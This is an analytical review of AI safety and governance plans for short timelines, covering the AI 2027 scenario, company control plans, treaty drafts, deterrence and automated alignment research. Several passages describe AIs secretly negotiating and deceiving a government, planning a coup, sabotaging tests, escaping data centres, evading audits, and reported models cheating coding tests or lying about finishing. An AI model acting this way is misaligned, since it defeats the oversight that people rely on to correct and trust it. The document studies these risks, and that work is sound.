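The authors' war games gave somewhat more reason for hope. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably a majority of them, the players badly wanted some kind of deal but did not trust each other to keep it. He thought it would be fairly easy to track where chips are and whether they are on, but finding out what they are being used for would take more research, and he wanted much more funding for it. The failure in December is therefore the authors' guess about two particular governments, and better verification might change the outcome.

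In February 2028 Safer-3 gives the President three options: do nothing, race hard or make a deal. He chooses to race, and the United States and China both start building robot factories and weapons. At a summit in June, the Americans warn that China's newest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer tests that the Chinese can run themselves. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks end without an agreement.

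The AIs make the deal themselves in July. DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and wants resources in space. The two divide those resources according to their relative power, then write a separate peace treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the public treaty.

They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements, along with chips that can run nothing else. Each country replaces its old chips a few at a time, in step with the other. Neither has to find every chip, because a country that breaks the treaty when the work is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own computers that now enforce the treaty, as well as the whole of the other country. Once most chips run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to cheat would first have to defeat its own computers that enforce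 the treaty.

This is an ingenious answer to the problem of trust but a poor model for a real treaty. It works only after somebody has built and aligned a superintelligence, so it comes too late to slow the race to build one. It also depends on deceiving one of the two governments. In 2030 China's AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests, and the Party falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. The race ending has almost the same treaty, with the same name for the new AI, but everyone dies because both of the AIs that negotiate it are misaligned.

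### How much luck the slowdown ending needs

MIRI's Harms called the race ending the only realistic one and wrote that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". His first objection was that a model as capable as Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would expect the committee to shut it down, and would escape from its data centre beforehand. The authors had considered this and thought the risk of being noticed would outweigh the benefits of escaping, but they admitted they could be wrong. If Harms is right, locking the shared memory would come too late to prevent the escape.

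He also doubted that national leaders would take misalignment so seriously. In his experience, people's concern about it depends heavily on what they already believed. Leaders are used to managing other people, so he expected them to ask for better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of AI. If one country stopped and went back to an older model, he thought the other would overtake it. If both paused, he thought people who wanted to go faster would take models to other countries and start again there. Only a worldwide moratorium seemed likely to work, and he thought that would be extremely hard to get.

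OpenBrain's lead may be unrealistic too. Harms expected the top American companies to stay close together, with no clear front-runner even in August 2027, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties. A company with rivals a few weeks behind could barely slow down without losing its lead. The government would then have to merge the companies before any of them slowed down, rather than a month afterwards.

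Other critics focused on the alignment work. In an 80,000 Hours video about the scenario, one expert said it looked like a fantasy that people slow down a little, use AI to solve alignment, and it "just works". The scenario's dates support him, since OpenBrain goes from a misaligned Agent-4 to an aligned Safer-2 in about three months, roughly the longest delay that Hobbhahn thought a company would accept. AI 2027 gives no strong reason why the problem should take three months rather than three years, and if it had taken three years, the slowdown would have failed.

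These are serious objections to the slowdown ending as a forecast, but they apply less to the individual measures. Keeping reasoning readable, separating a model's copies and bringing in outside experts would each make a scheming model easier to catch, even if the rest of the story went differently. The story does not support the belief that a company can race until it finds a problem, stop for a few months and then safely race again.

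Kokotajlo preferred slowing down to racing, but he largely agreed with the critics. He told 80,000 Hours that the slowdown was "not a safe plan", that it showed humanity "getting quite lucky", and that things could go terribly wrong at every point. He was troubled that a significant number of people at AI companies were aiming for something like it, hoping to win the race and then use part of their lead to work on safety. He thought most of the others were in effect aiming for the race ending, because they expected to sort out alignment as they went along. He wanted domestic rules on how companies build AI and international deals to extend those rules worldwide, an approach he and his colleagues later developed in *AI 2040*.

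## 2025: what the plans expect of governments and treaties

Hobbhahn left treaties and new laws out of his plan, but governments could still step in even if transformative AI is expected around 2027. They would have less time to act, though the early date may also frighten them into acting sooner.

The commenter who asked Hobbhahn for a companion plan made this point. The commenter liked his plan, but described it as one for a world in which governments do not get involved and technical tools are the main way to reach a good outcome. That was a reasonable thing to plan for. It also left out work that could make the American government more likely to step in, or more likely to do something useful if it did. A government-focused plan for the same date would include:

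- demonstrations of what dangerous models can do;
- briefings on misalignment for senior officials, given by people who have practised answering objections;
- emergency preparation, so that governments notice urgent risks and respond to them sensibly;
- plans for companies that have fallen far behind a leader, which might merge with it or join a costly campaign to make governments take the risk seriously;
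- designs for a national project or an international laboratory, and methods for verifying rules and treaties, ready before anyone in power asks for them.

Most of this work can be done in two or three years, and only verification might take longer. Hobbhahn already wanted demonstrations for politicians, and a briefing can be prepared in weeks.

The commenter expected people to reply that Washington would never react in time, but thought nobody could be confident of that. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and ChatGPT had drawn the government into AI policy more than many people had foreseen. Another commenter thought Hobbhahn's plan lacked an ending. A company that built a trustworthy automated researcher might still face rival states alarmed by its military and economic power, and the commenter saw no way to resolve that tension without governments.

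### Ten people inside a company

Some plans from January 2025 assume even less help than Hobbhahn's. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who works on AI control at Redwood Research, described four situations in which people might have to work on AI safety.

- A cautious company meets a "safety case" standard. He usually took this to mean less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the AI is trying hard to get past the safeguards.
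- A reasonable company is in a great hurry, so it takes much larger risks.
- An unreasonable company is in a hurry too, handles safety measures incompetently and won't put much effort into them.
- A country or company is fighting for its existence, and regards defeat as no better than an AI takeover.

Shlegeris focused on the case of an unreasonable company. He thought it pretty likely that, if transformative AI came soon, at least some leading companies would be no more willing to act on safety than such a company, and he worried that other people's plans relied too much on a responsible developer with a large lead.

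He imagined ten employees who take misalignment seriously at a company that only claims to. They might have 3% of the company's compute and very little political capital. Their safeguards have to take few resources, and the company will remove any that make someone else's job harder. People outside the company can help by designing methods that the ten can adopt. A responsible company that has fallen behind might do more good by researching safety for the leading company than by working on the risks of its own models.

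Rohin Shah thought this overestimated what ten people could do. He argued that almost any useful measure would affect other people's work, though the ten might manage to monitor the company's internal AI after the fact. He also thought 3% of the compute was far too much. He started from 1%, the share for ten people out of a thousand, and cut that to about 0.3% because safety work uses less compute and matters less to such a company. Shlegeris conceded that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

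Nothing in this plan depends on a government, but the ten people's jobs include collecting concrete evidence of the risk, which might create more political will. Another commenter pointed out that an irresponsible company would have good reason to stop them from publishing that evidence. A plan for such a company therefore has some need for government whistleblower protection.

### Race first, then hope for a pause

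Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) still includes international agreement, although its timetable is as short as Hobbhahn's. Clymer assumes that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. His imaginary company, called Magma like Karnofsky's, is at most a few months behind the frontier, and its only aim is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people using it.

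Clymer considered three outcomes for Magma. It might build AI researchers trustworthy enough to replace its own staff, join the other leading developers in a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it, which he called self-destruction. He preferred the pause whenever it was plausible, because handing the creation of superhuman minds to newly built AIs sounded crazy to him.

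For the years before that, he nevertheless advised Magma to race, giving up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety until AI makes software research about three times as fast as it was in 2024. He argued that models would not yet pose much extreme risk, and that rivals would not slow down just because Magma did. A company near the front also gains money, influence and better demonstrations of the danger.

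Magma's safety staff would spend most of this time preparing. They would warn the public, work out how to get reliable safety research from AI, and develop much stronger security. If this preparation helped AI make safety research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma would get more than six years' worth of progress in that time.

Clymer wanted government agencies involved in security from the start. Experts had told him that the strongest protection requires close collaboration with people whose job is breaking into companies, and that this could not wait until the last minute. He also wanted Magma to agree with other developers in advance on what would trigger a slowdown, and to improve methods for checking that everyone kept to the agreement.

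Clymer acknowledged that racing makes the pause he prefers harder to get, because it puts pressure on competitors and makes a company's warnings less credible. He expected these drawbacks to be small at first and to grow as models improve, which is a fair reason to slow down later rather than immediately. But waiting leaves the companies only months to arrange a pause, when each has the most to gain by continuing.

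Clymer's advice on self-destruction has a similar weakness. He recommended it mainly for a company that was likely to be left behind anyway. One commenter guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the major players would listen if the leading company announced that its AI was too dangerous, shut down and called for help, but thought they would ignore a company that was already behind. Clymer might reply that officials tend to suspect a lagging company of wanting to slow the leader, and that giving up its own models would show it was sincere.

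In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped Shlegeris develop his ideas, sorted the possibilities into Plans A to D by how much cooperation each assumes. Supporters of the plan that assumes the most cooperation usually think the odds are good if the world makes a reasonable attempt to build powerful AI slowly and under supervision. Sceptics think even that attempt would go badly by default, because people keep avoiding the hardest parts of alignment. The disagreement depends on how much each extra year improves the chance of success, which nobody knows.

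Sorting plans this way is useful to a safety team that doesn't know how much help it will get. The team can start with inexpensive monitoring and good evidence of danger, which are worth having in all of these cases.

### A national project

A government can also act without negotiating with anyone. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how Aschenbrenner's idea of a government project could work. They run the consultancy Gladstone AI, and over a year they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies.

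They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all of these companies. The United States also relied on Chinese factories for important data-centre parts, some of which could be used for spying or sabotage, and moving that production home would take years. In April 2025, many people in Silicon Valley believed that AI would be able to do most software engineering within a year. If they were right, Harris and Harris wrote, the country might have to start work within months on a fully secure data centre drawing a gigawatt of power.

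Hobbhahn had used long lead times to choose among security measures, whereas Harris and Harris saw them as a reason to pay for the measures immediately. They recognised the political difficulty, which also applies to treaties: few people will pay for security on this scale until they believe in the threat, and by then it's too late to build it.

The project would use each new AI ability to disrupt Chinese projects and gain more time. Like a treaty, this would slow China down, but it wouldn't require China's consent, and it would give China a reason to disrupt American projects in return. Harris and Harris also acknowledged that superintelligence might be impossible to control, in which case building it first would do the United States little good. They wanted a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked.

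Any plan of this kind depends on how far ahead the United States is. After DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning models, some people who had put the American lead at about two years cut their estimate to between three and twelve months. A lead that short leaves little time for safety work and makes an agreement with China more valuable.

### National laws first, or a treaty with a trigger

Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, started from the opposite end. They asked what would keep the world safe from superintelligence for at least 20 years, and then worked out which policies that would require. They divided the work into three phases:

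- In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that prevent anyone from building AI that people cannot control.
- In Phase 1, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer.
- In Phase 2, researchers develop a proper science of intelligence and use it to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

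This order suits a near date better than it might seem, because a country can begin Phase 0 with its own laws, without waiting for a treaty. Those laws will not restrain anyone abroad.

One of the proposed rules forbids AIs from improving other AIs. Miotti and colleagues tried to narrow it to "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A commenter replied that this still covers nearly every useful AI, including ChatGPT. Another objected that rules about large data centres do little to stop better algorithms, which let developers do more with fewer chips. The second objection is more serious for a plan meant to last 20 years.

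The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is less demanding. Countries would agree now on limits that apply only when AI comes close to escaping human control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* leaves that judgement to the AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models. Companies could still develop more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. That is 500 times lower than the 1% chance of escape in Shlegeris's safety-case standard, which he thought most companies would probably not meet.

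A TIME article published after the 2024 American election made the same proposal and admitted that getting China to accept and enforce it would be a major challenge. A treaty of this kind should be easier to sign than a ban, because at first it requires nobody to give anything up. But it works only if the institutes recognise the danger before it arrives and governments then enforce limits that suddenly require sacrifices.

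### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at MIRI thought it was too risky to wait for a trigger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Other countries would join for security and access to AI chips, or under pressure from sanctions.

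They wanted every country included because a partial halt would not last. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that a plan to race ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

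#### Limits on training

The draft limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips carry out.

| Type of training | Amount of compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor it |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
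| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is deliberately below what leading companies were already using. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not change them much.

Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition could make exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

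#### Tracking the chips

To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. The draft requires anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Someone could still cheat with a hidden cluster just under this size, but it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

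Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

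Scher and colleagues thought data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They were unsure about those with 1,000, and expected those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest features.

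Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

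#### Limits on research

The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues disliked the idea but thought it was necessary. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, after three years a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be as good as one that took 27 times as much compute when the agreement began. Governments could lower the compute limit threefold every year to compensate, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute needed, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did by a factor of about seven.

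The ban would cover research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues guessed that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in an approved training run, that would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

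Restrictions on research are much harder to enforce than the rules on chips, because two researchers can develop an idea in private, while a data centre needs land and a power supply. The draft's voting rules make the problem worse. If secret research succeeded, the coalition would have to lower its limits on training. Its director could do so at once, but only for thirty days, after which the United States or China could veto the change.

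#### Cheating, and the cost of waiting

The draft partly addresses Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret crash programme by gathering the chips into places that other governments can watch and, as a last resort, disable. Scher and colleagues conceded that a country that seized its own monitored chips might still move fast. They chose to keep the chips so that the world could still use existing AI, although destroying the chips and the factories would be safer because rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

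They acknowledged other drawbacks, including that America would lose its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They thought the abuse would be worse if a handful of people controlled superintelligence.

They also had a practical reason for acting early. Training a large new model is fairly easy to detect, but using an existing model for forbidden research is much harder to detect, because the same chips can run either a chatbot or an automated researcher. Once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, governments would have to watch how everyone uses it. If transformative AI is close, each year of delay makes a treaty more urgent and harder to enforce.

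Scher and colleagues did not think governments were ready to sign their draft, so they suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In the 2026 conference version, they presented the draft as a way to carry out a public statement from late 2025. Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

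### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that doesn't require a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The rival's enemies would sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks on the training or, if those failed, missile strikes on the data centres.

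They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it already roughly described the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to be clear about what would provoke them and how they would respond, and to build large data centres away from cities. They also wanted governments to co-operate to keep AI chips away from terrorists.

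Harris and Harris recommended a secret American crash project, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued against one because it would provoke sabotage.

Deterrence is attractive if transformative AI is two years away, because states already have hackers and missiles, but it depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. An intelligence explosion might come from better algorithms running on chips that a company already owns, and satellites would not detect it. A government that is unsure may strike too late, or start a war over a project that was years from success. Inspectors would reduce both dangers, but inspections require something close to a treaty. Some later proposals combine deterrence with a treaty by putting most of the world's compute under an international body while leaving each state able to intervene in an extreme case.

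### How long treaties take

People who leave treaties out of short-timeline plans usually say that treaties take too long. In January 2025, an arrival date of 2027 left two to three years to negotiate one. Some arms-control agreements took far longer than that, though not all did.

| Agreement | First talks | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | 1 year 9 months |
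| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| SALT I (limits on missile launchers) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Just under 3 years |
| START I (cuts in nuclear warheads) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |

START I is the best example for the pessimists. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it on and off for nine years. It then took another three to come into effect, partly because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing and the states that inherited its weapons had to join. SALT I, a more ordinary negotiation, took just under three years. At that speed, AI talks that began in January 2025 would have finished in late 2027, about when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*.

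The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the optimists' best example. Talks had dragged on for four years when the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments in October 1962. They signed within ten months, after final negotiations in Moscow that lasted less than two weeks. One person who replied to Hobbhahn thought the United States and China might similarly agree on an AI treaty in a few weeks to a year if governments and the public became alarmed enough.

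The details of that case are less encouraging. The negotiators moved quickly partly because they already had a draft from before the crisis, and partly because they left out the hardest question, underground nuclear tests, which were difficult to detect. The treaty banned tests only in the air, under water and in space. AI training is more like an underground test because, although a large data centre is easy to see, nobody can tell from outside what its chips are doing.

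The Washington Naval Treaty shows that governments can agree to painful cuts quickly, since the main naval powers took less than three months from the opening session to agree on limits that required them to scrap dozens of large warships. But warships are easy to count, and the treaty didn't last. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades, and one successful violation could defeat its purpose.

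Governments can also act before they have a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. Neither side had inspectors to check that the other kept its promises. The American and Chinese governments could announce a limit on training runs in the same way and work out inspections afterwards, but only if each could accept some doubt about the other's compliance until then.

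Verification could also begin quickly. Scher and colleagues thought governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Good monitoring devices built into the chips might take two to five years to develop, but until then inspectors could stay on site. A fast agreement is therefore possible, but it would be more intrusive than one that waited for better technology.

The argument that treaties take too long is strong when work starts from nothing and governments feel no urgency, but much weaker when experts have already drafted a treaty and frightened leaders want one. A crisis might frighten leaders, though it might also come after AI has started to automate research, when enforcement is hardest. Hobbhahn was right that a company should not count on a treaty, but a small group can draft one in a year or two. If nobody does because everyone expects a treaty to come too late,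 it will come too late. *AI 2027* has since been followed by a proposal from the same team that centres on slowing down, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### What each work keeps, postpones and drops

Most of these works include strong security, whatever their position on governments. They differ much more on who should slow the AI race and when.

| Work | Keeps | Postpones | Drops or rejects |
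|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Security; a government project; a lead over China | A deal with rivals, until America is clearly winning | A treaty between equals; ordinary regulation |
| *What's the short timeline plan?* | Monitoring, AI control and security inside the company | Basic research; safety culture | Major treaties and laws |
| *Ten people on the inside* | Cheap safeguards; evidence of danger; help from outsiders | Nothing in particular | Reliance on a responsible company |
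| *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* | Warnings; security; preparation for a coordinated pause | Slowing down, until AI makes research about three times as fast | An immediate halt |
| Harris and Harris | A secure national project; sabotage of rivals; oversight | Wide public access to what superintelligence can do | Reliance on the companies' own security |
| *A Narrow Path* | National laws now; international institutions soon after | Transformative AI, until people can control it | Racing to superintelligence |
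| *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* | A treaty now; AI safety institutes as judges | Restrictions, until AI is close to escaping control | An immediate halt |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deterrence; control of chips; security | Nothing in particular | An American crash project |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research; tracking of chips; inspections | Superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Racing; reliance on automated alignment research |

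## Whether the plans are coherent

Hobbhahn's plan leaves out treaties but still depends on a government, and it is not the only plan with conflicting parts. A second draft could fix some of these conflicts, but others arise because the plans allow only two or three years for work that nobody yet knows how to do.

### Premises that conflict

*What's the short timeline plan?* assumes no major treaty or large new law, yet it has the American government and military guarding the AGI project. Hobbhahn also listed several hopes without discussing them: that no war would pull resources away from safety, that no foreign government would sabotage the training runs, and that there would be "sufficiently good international AI governance". The last hope is hard to reconcile with the assumption that there will be no major treaty.

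In Hobbhahn's defence, a government can guard a company without a new law or a treaty, much as it already protects firms that build weapons, so the two premises are compatible in principle. They may not stay compatible for long, because a government that guards a data centre has decided that the work inside matters to national security. It will probably want a say in who uses the model and whether the company may pause. Hobbhahn's plan does not cover the possibility that officials worried about China would allow less than three months' delay, or that officials worried about the model would insist on more.

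As Hobbhahn admitted, a company that refuses a longer delay may also refuse to pay for readable reasoning. Money is easier to give up than time only while the company has chips to spare. Once it has automated its research, it will want to run AI researchers on every chip it owns. If readable reasoning doubles the computing power each one needs, the company can run only half as many, and its research will slow down.

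At that point, keeping the reasoning readable delays research. In *AI 2027*, going back to readable reasoning cuts OpenBrain's research speed from 70 times normal to about 20. Work that would have taken the old model a month now takes three and a half, and the extra two and a half months use up most of a three-month allowance. A company could avoid the inconsistency by setting one safety budget for both delay and running costs. It would then have to choose between a longer pause and readable reasoning, and its staff could see which it had chosen.

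### Winning a lead in order to give it up

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead over China and then use part of it for safety work. Clymer gave a company similar advice. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes the hopeful version, in which a cautious coalition keeps up with its competitors until its AI is very productive, then pauses dangerous research at the right time.

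There is a good reason to delay a pause until AI can speed up safety research. A company that pauses for two months before AI can do research gets two months of human work. If it waits until AI has made safety research ten times as fast, the same pause could give it up to twenty months' worth. A lead is therefore most useful for safety when the company also has the strongest commercial reason to keep it.

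Michael Dickens doubted that any company would switch its AI to alignment research. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025), he imagined the first company to build human-level AI, with its nearest competitor at most a few months behind. Companies already say they must keep improving their models to stay competitive, and he expected the leader to keep saying so until its AI was powerful enough to kill everyone.

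The obvious reply is that a company might reasonably race while its models are harmless and stop once they are dangerous. Dickens considered this, but said he would find it easier to believe if the companies were already putting safety first. The companies' published policies give his doubts some support. *Have we already lost?* (2026) complains that many of these policies never mention withdrawing a model from use, and that Anthropic has made its own much less strict.

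A leading company might still stop. Clear evidence that its own model was scheming would give it a reason it does not have today, and it would lose less by stopping if its competitors stopped too. But a plan to race and then stop is coherent only if it includes something that makes the company stop, such as the trigger that Clymer wanted companies to agree on in advance, backed by competitors or a government able to enforce it.

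### Using AI to show that AI is safe

Automated alignment research creates a circular problem. The company needs the research to find out whether its AI is trustworthy, but it can rely on the research only if the AI is trustworthy or people can check the work. In a later essay, *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Dickens treats the approach as an admission of defeat. He argues that companies planning to do this have a problem of unknown difficulty, don't think they can solve it themselves, and intend to rely on a method nobody has ever used.

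The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thought there was a way out of the circle, because people can check some kinds of research much more easily than others. For the easiest kind, they only have to see whether a score went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of doing so through experiments and mathematics. Their record is much worse in philosophy or in predicting the distant future, where they can do little except think about whether an argument is right.

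Much alignment research is ordinary science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. The AI could run huge numbers of experiments that people can check, including experiments on how to check the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists who know little string theory can use the AI to reproduce them. Success would be some reason to trust the same method of supervision on questions whose answers nobody knows.

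AI can already do the kind of work that is easiest to check. Anthropic reported that the methods its AI agents found for reducing misbehaviour did better than experienced researchers' ideas on set benchmarks.

#### What the bumpers can establish

The company still needs a first AI it can trust. Anthropic's "bumpers", the repeated audits and retraining described earlier, are meant to provide one. The proposal is a bet that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique will reveal this in time. No single technique has to be reliable. Anthropic thought half a dozen good ones would be enough, because a model trying to evade them all would have to:

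- keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, even while researchers were manipulating its inputs and internal states;
- tell real opportunities to do harm from a large number of fake ones;
- get past regular spot checks by people, without being much cleverer than they are.

Anthropic also proposed testing the bumpers by having researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeeded, the checks would need more work. The company would learn less from a failure, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the researchers could try only a few.

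How much a pass should reassure the company also depends on how rare aligned models are. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and wrongly pass one misaligned model in a hundred. If one training attempt in ten produces an aligned model, the first model to pass has about an 8% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the chance is about 50%. The company will not know the true success rate, but it can count its failures. It would need about nine attempts on average in the first case and about fifty in the second, so a model that passes after fifty attempts deserves much more suspicion than one that passes after nine.

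Hobbhahn's three-month limit might not leave time for many attempts. Anthropic warned that each attempt could waste much of an expensive training run. It also said that how a company responds to an ambiguous warning will depend partly on whether others are already taking greater risks. The bumpers therefore work best for a company that isn't in much of a hurry.

#### Whether an AI that doesn't scheme is good enough

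If the bumpers work and the company has an AI that is not scheming, it has met Hobbhahn's minimum requirement. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that such an AI could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is disastrously wrong. They work at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

Their argument starts from the problem that nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI is aligned by giving it a chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the powerful AI. People are often bad at this kind of judgement. An AI trained to win their approval will learn to produce research that looks right to them, and its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they miss.

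Some of these mistakes might be strange, such as an example from Bowkis and colleagues in which an AI writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file with "scheming test" in its name, which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Others are familiar. They cite 2026 company reports in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. A model can cheat or lie like this without any long-term plan to deceive its developers.

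Other sciences recover from such errors because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether, and experiments eventually helped change their minds. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't get the same opportunity, because a company that wrongly judges a powerful AI to be safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

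Human research has many of the same weaknesses, especially when people rush to meet a deadline. Carlsmith's approach would also limit the damage by starting with work that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AIs on research projects that people finished after the AI's training data ends, so that the right answers are known. They would also like an AI to condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could check.

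Hobbhahn called the absence of successful scheming a minimum. Their argument is an objection to his next step, using the AI's research to make sure that the next system is sufficiently aligned, and not to the minimum itself. An honest AI that makes mistakes nobody notices could fail at this step, as could a scheming one.

#### Whether companies would use it for alignment

A company with a trustworthy AI that can do research still has to decide what to use it for. Dickens pointed out that AI companies already have plenty of human-level intelligence in their staff and assign only a small share of it to alignment. He asked why, if it made sense to put most of their AI researchers on alignment, they don't put most of their human researchers on it now.

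Ryan Greenblatt replied that a small share might be enough. If a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, its safety workforce will grow more capable along with its AI. Hobbhahn forecasts that companies will have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028, and 5% of that would be between 500 and 50,000. Greenblatt also thought alignment might benefit more than other AI research from additional labour, because it is less limited by compute and some of it is pure theory. And someone might find an alignment solution that keeps working as models improve, whereas making AI more capable means finding one better algorithm after another.

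This is a good answer to the claim that the plan cannot work unless companies change their priorities, but it doesn't show that 5% is enough. The other 95% would be making the problem harder, and nobody knows how the two jobs compare in difficulty. Greenblatt guessed that the chance of success keeps rising as a company spends more on alignment. He thought even a few years' pause at roughly human-level AI would greatly improve the situation, but he did not expect one.

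### How much research fits into three months

Suppose a company spends its whole three-month delay on safety research, and its AI works at ten times human speed. The company gets thirty months' worth of research only if every part of the work speeds up tenfold, and some parts may not. The speed of the chips limits how quickly a large training run can finish, and people need time to read the results and decide what to do about them.

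Suppose that these slow parts make up a fifth of the work. The fifth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share. The overall speed-up is then:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Three months would therefore yield a little under eleven months of research. This calculation is called Amdahl's law, and computer engineers use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Making the AI even faster wouldn't help much. With an infinitely fast AI, the company would still get only fifteen months of research, because the slow fifth would take as long as before.

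| Share of the work that stays at human speed | Research done in three months if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Research done in three months if AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 300 months |
| 5% | 21 months | 50 months |
| 10% | 16 months | 28 months |
| 20% | 11 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 6 months |

The same correction applies to Clymer's hope that eight months of research at ten times the normal speed would give a company more than six years of progress. If a fifth of the work stayed at human speed, the company would get less than two and a half years of progress.

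Hobbhahn's hope of fitting a hundred years of safety research into less than one is much more demanding. If 1% of the work stays at human speed, that part alone takes a year, so the share done at human speed has to be below 1% however fast the AI is. If the AI does everything else a thousand times as fast as people, that share can be at most about 0.9%.

For comparison, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* modelled how much ordinary AI progress might fit into one year once AI improves its own software. It put the chance of at least three years' progress at about 60%, and of at least ten years' at about 20%. These estimates are for AI as a whole, and safety research could go faster or slower, but they still make a hundred years' progress look very optimistic.

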